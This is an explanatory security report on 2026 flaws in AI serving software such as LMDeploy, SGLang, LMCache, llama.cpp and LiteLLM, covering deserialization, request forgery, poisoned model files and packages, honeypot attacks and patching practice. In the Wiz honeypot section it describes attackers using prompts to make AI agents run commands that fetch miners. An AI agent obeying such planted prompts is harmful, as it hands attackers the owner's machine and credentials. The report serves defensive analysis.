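NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* records the flaw in LMDeploy, in a feature that splits the work of answering between servers. LMDeploy checked each message's type only after pickle had unpacked it, by which time any hidden code had already run. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, a guide to fixing the flaw, an attacker didn't need to reach LMDeploy's messaging port, because they could use the web interface to make the server connect to a machine of their choice and accept a pickle from it. A firewall rule protecting the messaging port would not have stopped that, but restricting the server's outbound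 connections could have. LMDeploy version 0.16.0 fixes the flaw.

### SGLang's long series of repairs

Pickle can be hard to remove from a program once many features depend on it, as SGLang shows. In March 2026 Orca Security published three pickle flaws in SGLang and counted more than 20 places where its code loaded pickles. Two of the flaws let anyone who could reach the right port run code if the operator had turned on an optional feature, which was generating images and other media for one flaw and splitting work between machines for the other. The third was in a script for replaying crash records, so an attacker had to get someone to open a malicious file. CERT/CC says version 0.5.10 fixes all three.

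Another group, Antiproof, independently found one of the same flaws and reported it to SGLang's maintainers the day before Orca published. It also reported three others. When CERT/CC published those three in May, the maintainers hadn't replied and there was no official patch.

Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another flaw, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup system for models that are split into specialised parts across several machines. The flaw again involved pickle and a ZeroMQ connection that required no login. CERT/CC got no reply from the maintainers and knew of no patch, though Action1, which sells patching software, lists one as available in *CVE-2026-14890*. The maintainers had started replacing pickle with msgpack, and operators could turn pickle off for internal messages,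 but it was still on by default.

On July 30 CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, again without patches. One was in SGLang's "safe" pickle reader, which relied on a list of forbidden functions, a common but incomplete defense. An attacker could get past it by using a dangerous function that wasn't on the list. A list of permitted functions is safer because it blocks anything the programmers forgot.

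Another of the six, CVE-2026-15978, could let an attacker steal the weights without taking control of the machine. If the operator hasn't set an access key, an outsider can instruct SGLang to start broadcasting its weights and then trigger the transfer. Software for running large models includes these functions so that several machines can load the same weights. CERT/CC describes this as a possible attack and doesn't report a theft. Setting an access key removes the condition this attack requires, and restricting outbound traffic would make such a large transfer harder to complete.

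Some of these flaws affect only operators who use particular features, and most matter little on a server that outsiders can't reach, so not every SGLang server was open to attack throughout 2026. But even an operator who installed each fix promptly would have had several periods with a known flaw and no patch, when the only protection was to restrict network access or turn features off.

### LMCache and llama.cpp in autumn 2026

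LMCache is an add-on that lets vLLM and similar servers store and share their KV caches to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed an unpatched flaw in it with a CVSS score of 9.8, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, is again a ZeroMQ connection that accepts pickles from anyone, and LMCache unpacks the pickle before checking the message. The first affected version came out in October 2025, a month before Lumelsky's warning, and the flaw remained for almost a year after the warning.

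The flaw is in a mode where the cache runs as a separate server. By default, that server accepts messages only from programs on the same machine. To share a cache between machines, the operator must give the server a network address, which can expose it to outsiders. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters, made the server listen on every network connection. JFrog says the program also ran with full administrator rights in the project's official packages, so an attacker would have had those rights too.

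A fix was available by October 16. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 replaced pickle with a restricted plain-data format, kept the example servers off the network and removed the administrator rights. The messages already used msgpack before the fix, but one type of message could contain a pickle. SGLang's maintainers will have to avoid the same problem as they switch formats.

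That default did not cover the whole product. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more published flaws from October 7. One concerns a management server that listened on every network connection by default and had no login. Anyone who reached it could read the credentials in its environment variables and delete cached data. An operator who had checked only the port in JFrog's advisory could have missed this server.

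llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on anything from laptops to servers, has an optional component, the RPC server, that spreads a model over several machines. The flaw disclosed in November is in this component and does not involve pickle. According to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, the RPC server did not check the destination of a copy when that destination was an empty tensor (an array with no numbers in it). An attacker could use this to write to memory that the operation should not have touched, and so crash the server or possibly run code.

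The developers released the fix, build b12658, on November 24, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-137567. Faisal gives its severity score as 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. Nobody had reported attacks or published working attack code. Someone who runs llama.cpp on one machine and has never started the RPC server is not affected.

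The component has a bad record, though. Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* describes an earlier flaw in which a zero in one field also made the program skip its checks. After the developers fixed it, NVD's *CVE-2026-78147 Detail* recorded a different flaw in the same function. Faisal cites an analysis in which the November flaw is the component's third critical one in about five weeks. The developers' documentation already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against using it on an open network. A group whose model is too big for any one of its machines may use it anyway.

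### When the model file is the attack

Most of the attacks described so far in this section require the attacker to send the server a message. An attacker can also publish a malicious model and wait for an operator to download it. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not prevent this, because the operator brings the model inside the network.

CVE-2026-5760 is a flaw in how SGLang handles chat templates. A chat template, usually included in the model file, specifies how to arrange a conversation before the model processes it. SGLang fills in the template with Jinja2, a common Python tool whose templates can contain small expressions. Jinja2 has a restricted mode for untrusted templates, but SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, used the unrestricted mode, so an attacker could hide Python code in the template. According to CERT/CC, the code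 runs once the operator has loaded the model and somebody sends a request to the reranking function.

CERT/CC published the flaw in April 2026 without a patch or a reply from the maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* now lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The flaw scores 9.8, the same as LMCache's, although an attack requires the operator to choose the attacker's model. The two flaws need different defences despite having the same score.

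The file in this attack was in GGUF, a format that stores weights and settings together and, unlike pickle, isn't designed to run code. Avoiding pickle therefore doesn't make a model file safe. CraftedSignal's *llama.cpp Integer Overflow Vulnerability Leading to Potential RCE* describes another attack, in which a GGUF file contains array sizes that make llama.cpp miscalculate how much memory it needs. The program then writes past the end of the memory it set aside, which may let the file's author run code. Tokarev and Itach (2026) list ten llama.cpp flaws in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, a report for the security company Cyera. They couldn't complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, and five flaws were still open when they checked on June 1.

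Older weight files are often pickles. PyTorch can load them in a mode that accepts only weights, but one of SGLang's July flaws was that it could fall back to loading the whole pickle when it took weights from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. vLLM had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-24357.

Some models include code on purpose. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to publish the program that computes it, because existing software can't. Hugging Face's library runs such code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same rights as any other program the user runs. According to *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) from CERT.hr, Croatia's national cybersecurity team, LMDeploy versions up to 0.12.3 had this option permanently switched on, so users couldn't refuse, and there was no patch when the entry appeared in June.

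In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues measured how common this practice is. From a list of 15 model-sharing platforms, they kept the five that were public, supported custom code and let them collect information on every model: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. They looked for a "custom code" label or for files that loading software runs automatically based on their names. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they included everything.

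This gave the researchers around 45,000 repositories with custom code. Many of these contain old scripts that never run when someone loads the model, so the team traced which files the loading process could reach and analysed only those. They used Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep to search the code for known kinds of weakness, and YARA to look for patterns typical of malicious software. They also compared the platforms' safeguards and read more than 600 discussions among developers.

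Siddiq and colleagues found that people widely rely on unsafe defaults, that platforms differ in how strictly they enforce protections, and that many developers don't understand what the option allows. The figure of 45,000 includes all repositories with custom code, whether or not they are dangerous. The scanning programs flag suspicious patterns, many of which an attacker could never use. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models, so at most about 2% of models seem to come with custom code. But a small share of repositories can account for much of the use, and the paper's example of a model loaded with the option on is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models.

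The study considers three ways an attacker might get malicious code to a user. They could publish an altered copy of a popular model, hijack a trusted developer's account, or tamper with the files on the way to the user, including cached copies. Checking the publisher's name helps with the altered copy but not with the hijacked account. An operator gets more protection by reviewing the code once, keeping an internal copy of that exact version, and loading new models on a machine that has no valuable credentials and can't connect to the internet. Someone who tries a dozen models in an afternoon is unlikely to do this much work for each.

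### Why the same flaws come back

Lumelsky argues that developers copy unsafe code because open-source AI projects compete on performance and move very fast. Response speed explains only part of the problem. Triton needed shared memory to avoid moving large amounts of data, but it could have checked who owned a region when a client registered it, which happens far less often than inference. Meta, Modular and LMCache all replaced pickle without abandoning the features that used it. The pace of development seems the more important cause, because pickle can handle nearly any Python object with no extra work, while programmers using a safer format have to define each kind of message.

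Documentation doesn't always slow the spread of these flaws. Orca points out that Python's manual warns against opening pickles from untrusted sources, but a programmer can use ZeroMQ's convenience function without typing the word "pickle". Lumelsky adds that AI coding tools repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. That could spread the pattern without anyone copying a file, though Lumelsky doesn't trace any of these flaws to such a tool.

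Most of the flaws also depend on an assumption that only trusted machines can connect. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* makes this assumption explicit by rating a vLLM pickle flaw as moderate instead of critical, partly because Red Hat's products keep vLLM machines on an isolated network by default. The rating is sensible for attacks by outsiders, but an intruder who already controls one of the machines can use the unprotected messaging connections to get into all the others. LMCache's example settings show how easily an operator can end up without the isolation the developers assumed.

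Copied flaws are harder to repair because fixing the original code doesn't fix the copies. When vLLM changed its engine, the file that SGLang had adapted from it stayed the same. Operators can't easily see the connection either, because security scanners usually compare the names and versions of installed packages with lists of known flaws, so a CVE number for vLLM doesn't produce a warning about SGLang. Searching the code itself for unsafe uses of pickle would find the copies. Judging by Orca's count of more than 20, such a search of SGLang would probably not have taken long.

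## LMDeploy, April 2026: attacked within hours of disclosure

The researchers who published the flaws in Triton, SGLang and LMCache did not report any attacks that used them. LMDeploy, an inference server developed at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a less severe flaw, CVE-2026-33626, but someone tried to exploit it within 13 hours of its appearance in GitHub's main advisory database.

### Fetching a picture from the wrong address

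Some models that LMDeploy serves can answer questions about pictures. When a user sends a link to a picture, the server downloads the picture for the model. Versions before 0.12.3 fetched any address without checking whether it was internal, according to MITRE's *LMDeploy Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026), the official record of the flaw.

This is server-side request forgery. Instead of a picture link, a stranger could send the address of the cloud metadata service, which might return the operator's credentials, or the address of a database on the same machine. The database may accept any connection from that machine because its owner expects the firewall to block everyone else. Even a failed fetch can help the attacker, because the error may differ depending on whether a database is running at that address.

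Orca Security found the flaw and demonstrated it on a researcher's own machine. According to GitHub's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), the researcher gave LMDeploy's image-loading function the address of a small listening program, which recorded a connection. This shows that the function would connect to an internal address. The advisory also says an attacker would receive cloud credentials, but the demonstration didn't include that step. The function expects an image, and the metadata service would return the credentials as text, so it isn't obvious that they would reach the attacker.

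The official record classifies CVE-2026-33626 as server-side request forgery and gives it a CVSS score of 7.5. The flaw doesn't by itself let an attacker run code on the server. Accounts that describe it as unsafe deserialization are wrong. It is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-76850, the LMDeploy pickle flaw.

By default, LMDeploy's server listened on every network interface and required no access key, which made the flaw easier to reach. Requiring a key would have blocked anyone without one, but any customer with a valid key could still have sent a malicious link.

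### Eight minutes on a decoy

Sysdig, which sells software that monitors cloud servers, describes the attack in *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Shortly after the advisory appeared, Sysdig set up a honeypot with a vulnerable version of LMDeploy. The first attack reached the honeypot at 03:35 UTC on April 22. No company's data was at risk, and Sysdig doesn't report any attack on a working LMDeploy service.

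The attacker sent ten requests in eight and a half minutes. In the first, the attacker asked the model to describe a "picture" at the address where Amazon's metadata service provides credentials. The second was an attempt to reach Redis, a data store that AI services often use for cached prompts, on the server itself. A few minutes later, the attacker sent a link to a public service that logs incoming connections, much like the callback test the Ray attackers used.

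The attacker then read LMDeploy's list of functions and tried one that disconnects machines sharing the work of answering prompts. The request didn't name a machine, so it was probably a test of whether a stranger could use the function. The last three requests went to addresses on the server where a second web service, a MySQL database and an ordinary web server usually run.

Those last three requests arrived within 36 seconds, so Sysdig thinks a script sent them. But a person could have typed them at that pace, and the rest of the session was slower. Sysdig also suggests that the attacker switched between two models in case one refused. That would not have helped much, because the server fetches an image before a model can refuse it.

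Sysdig argues that a language model can write an attack from an advisory this detailed. That's plausible in general, but this attacker may not have needed one. Sysdig says no public attack code existed on GitHub or in the main collections of such code, but the advisory itself included a worked example, and the attacker's first request used the same model and internal address as that example. Nearly ten hours before the attack, CISA had also marked the flaw in MITRE's record as having a public demonstration.

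Leaving out the example might have slowed this attacker, but probably not for long. LMDeploy is open source, so anyone can compare the fixed version with the old one and see which check was missing. Operators need some of the same details to block an attack while they prepare to install the patch.

### When the clock starts

Sysdig counts 12 hours and 31 minutes from the advisory's appearance in GitHub's main database, at 15:04 UTC on April 21, to the first recorded attack. The LMDeploy project had already published the advisory on its own page on April 18, three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig doesn't count from that date because GitHub has no easy way to search projects' own advisories. But the official CVE record, which named the faulty function, came out on the evening of April 20, 31 hours before the attack.

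The right starting point depends on who is asking. An operator whose alerts came from GitHub's main database had 12 and a half hours to act, while an attacker who followed new CVE records had 31 hours to prepare. The same problem affects the intervals that security companies measured for other AI software in 2026:

| Flaw | Reported interval | Starting point | Interval from the earliest public notice |
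|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 12 hours 31 minutes | GitHub's main listing | 3 days 12 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 36 hours 7 minutes | GitHub's main listing | 5 days 7 hours |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | About 20 hours | Advisory on GitHub | About 20 hours |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | "Within hours" | Assignment of the CVE number | About 15 days |

The LiteLLM flaw was a SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a program's database queries. The gateway put the caller's access key straight into a query, so a stranger could send a false key that contained commands. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), another Sysdig report, describes an attacker who directly targeted the three tables holding virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment settings. Clark saw no sign that the attacker obtained or used a working key, and presents the case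 as evidence of speed and precision rather than a confirmed compromise.

Langflow, a tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, had a flaw that allowed remote code execution without a login. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports attacks from six addresses in the first 48 hours, all on honeypots that Sysdig had set up within hours of the advisory. Four of the addresses sent identical test code and probably belonged to one operator. About 25 hours after the advisory, another attacker was copying environment variables, where Langflow users commonly keep database logins and keys for model providers.

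MLflow, which companies use to track and deploy models, had a request forgery flaw like LMDeploy's. An earlier version had added a check on addresses, but according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the check covered only the first address, so MLflow would follow a redirect to an unchecked internal address. The flaw was more useful to a thief than LMDeploy's because MLflow returned the fetched text to the caller.

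Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* quotes the security company watchTowr as saying that attackers were extracting cloud credentials. In Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), a watchTowr analyst more cautiously described honeypot evidence of attempts to extract them. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on August 19, two days after the CVE was assigned. The listing means CISA had evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't show how many companies lost anything.

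MLflow's history is also relevant to repairing LMDeploy. The check that Orca suggested in the advisory looks up a link's address and rejects it if it is private, but does nothing about redirects. Sysdig says the check in version 0.12.3 blocks every internal address this attacker tried, but that doesn't mean it blocks every way of reaching one.

Operators who watched the LMDeploy, LiteLLM and MLflow projects' own announcements could have learned of each flaw days before the first recorded attack. Most projects let people subscribe to releases and advisories, so a company that runs five AI programs needs only five subscriptions. A scanner that searches for CVE numbers would have missed the MLflow flaw for its first two weeks.

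### Wiz's 90 days of honeypots

Each of Sysdig's reports covers one flaw. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers a wider range of attacks, using honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and other services. Wiz recorded what visitors did over 90 days and grouped the attacks into three patterns.

The first pattern involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools such as databases and code repositories. Attackers used two flaws in LiteLLM's MCP features. One caused the gateway to treat callers who failed to log in as unrestricted users. The other let attackers run commands through a function for testing a new tool's settings. Other groups later combined this flaw with another to get in without logging in. On Wiz's honeypots, attackers used the testing function to install a cryptocurrency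 miner. Their program sent back a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed, and deleted its files from the disk while the miner kept running in memory.

In the second pattern, attackers sent prompts to make an AI agent run a command on its own machine. The command contacted an address the attacker controlled, which confirmed that it had run even if the agent's answer didn't show it. In successful sessions, the attackers ended by installing another miner. Wiz observed the commands but not the prompts, so the prompt in its report is a reconstruction based on known techniques. The commands are still good evidence that something made these agents run an attacker's code.

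The third pattern was what attackers did once inside. Some read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, where an ordinary search for password files would not have found it. Others tried the example administrator key that many LiteLLM operators never change, then asked the model to identify itself. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. One attacker hid a miner in a folder named like the settings folder for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

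These details show that some attackers had adapted their tools to AI software, but not how common such attackers are. Wiz, which sells products that detect the three patterns, doesn't give the number of honeypots, attacks or attackers, so readers can't calculate how often a typical server would face any of them.

Honeypots have other limits that more data would not remove. They hold no real customer data or models, so an intruder finds nothing worth stealing and may leave early. They attract people who scan the whole internet, so we learn little from them about attackers who target a particular company and enter through an employee's account. A skilled intruder may also recognise a decoy and avoid it.

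The visitors' motives are often unclear too. The company GreyNoise recorded 1,688 request forgery sessions against its decoys in 48 hours over Christmas, and Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* notes that some may have come from security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. The same could be true of the LMDeploy visitor, who used a callback service that professional testers also use. However, it would be reckless for a researcher to try to disconnect another company's machines, and an operator has to respond the same way whether the visitor is a researcher or an attacker.

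The time from disclosure to the first attack on a honeypot only roughly indicates how soon real servers are attacked. Somebody may have attacked a real server earlier, particularly since Sysdig set up its LMDeploy and Langflow decoys only after disclosure. But a company with one server would usually have longer, because the first hit on a large group of decoys is the earliest of many. The intervals are best read as evidence that attacks can start within a day.

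Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its honeypots. Some attackers used exposed AI services in a way the owner of a real server might not expect, running their own hacking agents against other organisations. The owner would pay for the computing and might also appear to be the source of the attack.

### Patching a service that has to keep running

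Patch management means finding out which updates a company needs, deciding their order and installing them without breaking the service. It starts with an inventory of the company's software. Sysdig says teams often install model-serving software outside the normal security review. When that happens, nobody may realize that an LMDeploy advisory applies to one of the company's servers. A useful inventory lists each program's exact version, who can restart it, whether it can be reached from the internet, and which credentials it holds. It also has to include components bundled with other products, such as Triton's Python backend.

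The operator then has to decide what to fix first. Severity scores alone would have been a poor guide to the LMDeploy flaw. It scored 7.5, below the usual scale's 9.0 threshold for a critical rating, so a company that rushed only critical patches would have left it for later.

CISA's directive of June 2026 instead sets deadlines by four factors, including whether the machine is exposed to the internet. According to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, exposure is the only factor that describes the machine rather than the flaw. It is also the one an operator can change. Taking a system off the public internet can lengthen its deadline, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). The deadlines are three, 14 or 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. When CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, more than 60% of cases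 could wait for an upgrade and only 1% needed a fix within three days, few enough for an agency to realistically rush.

Even these deadlines would have been too long to stop the LMDeploy attacker. The directive came out two months after the attack, but agencies got two weeks to fix a similar MLflow flaw that was in the catalog. LMDeploy's flaw was not in the catalog when Sysdig wrote, and CISA rated it as giving only partial control, so any deadline for fixing it would probably have been at least as long. The catalog is a good way to find neglected old flaws, but it can't warn operators about attacks that nobody has recorded yet.

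Installing the patch takes some care because restarting an inference server interrupts its users. Suppose the insurance company in the earlier example runs its chat assistant on four identical servers that share requests through a load balancer. The company first installs the new version on one server that receives no customer traffic. Staff run a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers, speed and memory use with those of the old version. They also use their own harmless test page to check that the faulty function now refuses internal addresses.

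If the test goes well, the load balancer sends a small share of real requests to the updated server. The company then replaces the others one at a time, which engineers call a rolling replacement. Before restarting each server, the company drains it, meaning that the load balancer stops sending it new requests while it finishes the answers in progress. The restart clears the KV cache, but the chat histories are in the web interface's database, so another server can continue a conversation by reprocessing it from the start.

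If each server takes 10 minutes to drain and 35 to restart, load the weights and check the result, updating all four one at a time takes three hours. The other three have to handle everyone's requests while one is being updated, so each should normally run at no more than 75% of its capacity. A company with only one server must accept an interruption or rent a second. Until all four servers are updated, the load balancer can still pass an attacker's request to one running the old version.

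A temporary block can protect the service during that gap, or for longer if the new version fails its tests. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests using a proxy to remove or rewrite image links, or switching off the models that accept images. Users would lose a feature for a day or two, which seems acceptable.

Amazon's newer metadata service offers more lasting protection. It requires a session token, which a program must get with a type of request that LMDeploy's picture loader can't send. If the operator turns off the older service, the loader can no longer fetch the credentials. Sysdig calls this the most worthwhile single measure against this kind of flaw. It wouldn't protect a Redis or MySQL database on the same machine, so those still need their own passwords.

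Filters that look for suspicious text are less reliable. For LiteLLM, Clark recommends a proxy that rejects access keys containing quotation marks, brackets or database commands. A stricter rule would accept only characters found in the company's genuine keys.

Blocking attacks or patching the server doesn't protect credentials that an attacker has already copied. Sysdig and Clark both advise operators to replace the credentials on any vulnerable server that was reachable from the internet. Under CISA's guidance for the most urgent flaws, as summarised by Inside Privacy, agencies are to collect evidence and apply critical patches within 24 hours of a flaw's entry in the catalog, then report within 72 hours on whether anyone got in.

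### A weekly and a monthly cycle

Two hypothetical companies each have an LMDeploy server open to the internet when the flaw appears in GitHub's main database on Tuesday, April 21. One installs updates every Sunday at 03:00 UTC, and the other at the same hour on the first Sunday of each month. Neither makes exceptions for urgent patches.

| | Weekly cycle | Monthly cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw listed | April 21, 15:04 | April 21, 15:04 |
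| First recorded attack | April 22, 03:35 | April 22, 03:35 |
| Patch installed | April 26, 03:00 | May 3, 03:00 |
| Open after the first recorded attack | Almost 4 days | Almost 11 days |
| Average wait if flaws appear at random times | 3.5 days | About 15 days |
| Longest wait | 7 days | 35 days |

The company that updates monthly was lucky with the timing. If the listing had come just after the April update, its server would have stayed unpatched for four weeks. Many organisations take longer. Verizon's median of 43 days for flaws in CISA's catalog would have left the server unpatched until June 3, though Sysdig's Langflow report puts the median time to deploy patches at about 20 days.

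Moving from a monthly to a weekly patching cycle removes most of the exposure, but both companies were still vulnerable when the attack came. They needed a separate procedure for urgent flaws. The listing appeared at 4 p.m. London time and the attack came at about 4:30 the next morning, so a company whose staff read the alert at 9 a.m. would have been too late. Staff could have blocked image links before going home and installed the patch the next day.

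Most companies can't keep staff on call for every advisory, and they don't have to. If only employees can reach a server, through a login on a private network, its patches can usually wait for the weekly update. Companies that offer their model to the public most need a procedure for urgent patches.

### The poisoned LiteLLM packages

Updating quickly also has risks, because an update can contain malicious code. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that contained code to steal credentials. They uploaded them to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Both versions appeared on LiteLLM's real page, so an operator who avoided imitations could still have installed one. PyPI blocked them within hours, but systems that automatically fetched the newest version could have downloaded one before then.

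This is a serious objection to simply telling companies to update faster. A company that waited a week before installing anything new would have avoided both packages, but any LMDeploy server it ran would have stayed vulnerable for more than six days after the first recorded attack.

Pinning, which means specifying the exact version a server may install, avoids part of this trade-off. A server pinned to an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have installed the poisoned releases until somebody chose to upgrade to them. The packages LiteLLM depends on have to be pinned too, since any of them could carry the same kind of code. A careful operator also records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so that the installer rejects a package whose contents have changed.

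Pinning a software version creates its own risk if nobody revisits the pin. The SQL injection flaw affected LiteLLM versions from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7, a range that includes both poisoned releases. An operator who responded to the March attack by pinning the version just before those releases would have avoided the malware but been vulnerable to the injection a month later.

The operator therefore needs a rule for which updates can skip the waiting period. A reasonable one is to hold ordinary releases for a week and speed up only a version that a security advisory lists as the fix. Nobody had identified the poisoned versions as a fix for a flaw, so this rule would have delayed them. The official record for LMDeploy, by contrast, listed version 0.12.3 as the fix and linked to the source code change, so a programmer could read the change before installing the update.

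An attacker who controlled a project's accounts could also publish a false advisory, so updates that skip the waiting period still need a check on their source. The attackers in March uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, outside LiteLLM's normal release process. Comparing the package with the project's public code, or building it from reviewed code, could have exposed the difference. Most small companies won't do that for every release, but they could do it, or pay a supplier to do it, for the few that skip the waiting period.

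Temporary blocks help here too, because they don't require installing new code. A company that blocks picture links within an hour has time to examine the patch. Egress control limits the damage if the examination misses something, since malicious code in an update has to send stolen credentials somewhere. LiteLLM needs to contact its model providers, but it rarely needs to contact an unfamiliar address.

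## LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, 2026: stolen keys and lasting access

In August 2026 Microsoft described three intrusions that went much further than the eight-minute look around Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy. The intruders broke into a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server and a Kestra server. RAGFlow finds passages in a company's documents and adds them to a model's prompt, and Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks. All three programs hold keys and passwords for other systems, though none needs a model's weights. The intruders went after those credentials in all three cases and also mined cryptocurrency in two.

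Microsoft doesn't name the victims or estimate how common such intrusions are, and it sells the monitoring software it recommends for detecting them. Its report lists one internet address used to probe more than one of the targeted AI programs. The same people may therefore have been behind several of the intrusions, but Microsoft doesn't attribute them to any group.

### Running commands without a key

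LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through MCP, and some of those tools are programs that the gateway starts on its own machine. Before saving a new tool, a user could ask the gateway to test it, and the request specified the command to run. LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid key but did not check the user's role. Anyone with even a low-privilege key could therefore run any command with the gateway's rights, according to *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)* (2026), an entry in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

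Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, wrote in *Security Update* that nobody could exploit this without logging in. Version 1.83.7, the first stable version with their fix, starts only programs on a short list and lets only administrators use the test. The list includes Python, which runs whatever code the caller passes to it, so the administrator requirement probably provides most of the protection.

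Their reassurance depended on the login check, which could fail because of a flaw in Starlette, the Python library beneath LiteLLM's web interface. A web request contains a path, which identifies the function the caller wants, and a Host header, which names the site. Starlette joined the two to reconstruct the full web address without checking that the header was well formed. It then used the original path to choose which function to run, while LiteLLM's login check used the path in the reconstructed address. An attacker could send a malformed header that made the two paths differ, so that the login check used the path of a public page, which needs no key, while Starlette ran a protected function. The security company X41 D-Sec found the flaw, CVE-2026-48710, in January 2026, and its *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) advises programmers to base security decisions on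 the original path.

On June 1 researchers confirmed that an outsider could use the bypass to reach LiteLLM's tool test and run commands without a key, according to Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing, rates the combination 10.0. On its own, the LiteLLM flaw scored 8.7, partly because it required a key. Starlette's project rated its own flaw 6.5, which SecWest's *BadHost* calls too low. A company that rushed only critical patches would have postponed both, as with LMDeploy.

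Version 1.83.7 fixed the command flaw, but LiteLLM's own fix for the bypass came in 1.84.0, according to its *Fixed in 1.84.0+*. An operator who stopped at 1.83.7 and kept an old copy of Starlette could still have left other management functions open to strangers.

Many AI programs run in containers, which makes Starlette harder to update. A container is a program packaged with the libraries it needs, and it starts from a stored copy called an image. Updating Starlette on the machine doesn't change the copy inside the image, so the operator has to rebuild the image and replace the running container. OSTIF managed the vLLM audit in which X41 D-Sec found the flaw, and its *BADHOST* (2026) describes slow uptake of the fixed version as a serious concern.

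Until an operator upgrades, a proxy that rejects malformed Host headers can block the bypass. OSTIF says several common proxies stop its demonstration by default, but LiteLLM warns that a proxy may not fully protect the gateway if it passes the header on unchanged. Because the protection depends on a few lines of configuration, operators should test the proxy and still upgrade.

CISA added the LiteLLM command flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws on June 8 and gave federal agencies until June 22 to deal with it. That deadline came more than eight weeks after GitHub's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026) dates to April 25, and three weeks after Horizon3.ai confirmed the chain. In the CVE record, CISA also rates the attack as impossible to automate. That rating makes sense if the attacker needs a key, but much less so once an attacker can skip the login.

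CISA did not list the Starlette flaw until September 2, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Wiz says outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks using both flaws, though CISA's June entry lists ransomware use as unknown.

### Inside the LiteLLM gateway

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers got in through the exposed LiteLLM gateway. It considers the evidence consistent with the two-flaw chain but doesn't claim to have proved that they used it. An attacker with a stolen key, or with LiteLLM's example administrator key, could have run commands without the bypass.

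The attackers' commands ran with the gateway's permissions. The attackers first searched its environment variables for anything that looked like a key, password or database address, and sent what they found to their own server. Their script tried three ways of sending the data in turn, in case one was missing or blocked. Some of their code had the tidy structure and explanatory comments that people associate with AI-written programs, but Microsoft draws no conclusion about who or what wrote it. Microsoft is more careful here than Oligo, which drew an inference from similar signs in the Ray attacks.

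Next, the attackers downloaded a program, saved it under the name of the Python interpreter and launched it with options that made it look like a service manager. LiteLLM is written in Python, so an administrator checking running programs would expect to see that name. The program checked whether it could get administrator rights without a password, listed the open ports and searched for rival miners. The attackers then changed low-level processor settings to speed up mining and deleted other miners' scheduled tasks.

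The attackers also used the stolen database address, which included a login, to connect to the gateway's database on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They copied the table of models and provider settings and the table of virtual keys, and sent them out in small encoded pieces. The database's encryption probably didn't help much, since the attackers had already read the environment variables, which normally include the decryption secret. Unlike the attacker who targeted similar tables on Sysdig's honeypot, they got real data. Microsoft doesn't report whether anyone used the keys afterwards.

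Microsoft recommends putting the database on a private network and limiting the gateway's database permissions. Both are sensible, but they would have done little to prevent this theft, because the connection came from the gateway, used the gateway's login, and read tables that the gateway needs. A firewall that allowed connections only to the company's model providers and other approved services would have been more useful, because it would have affected all three of the script's ways of sending data.

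The firewall should cover DNS lookups, the queries that turn names into network addresses. The attackers' programs sent regular callbacks, some encoded in the names they looked up. A company's network may let such lookups out even when it blocks ordinary connections.

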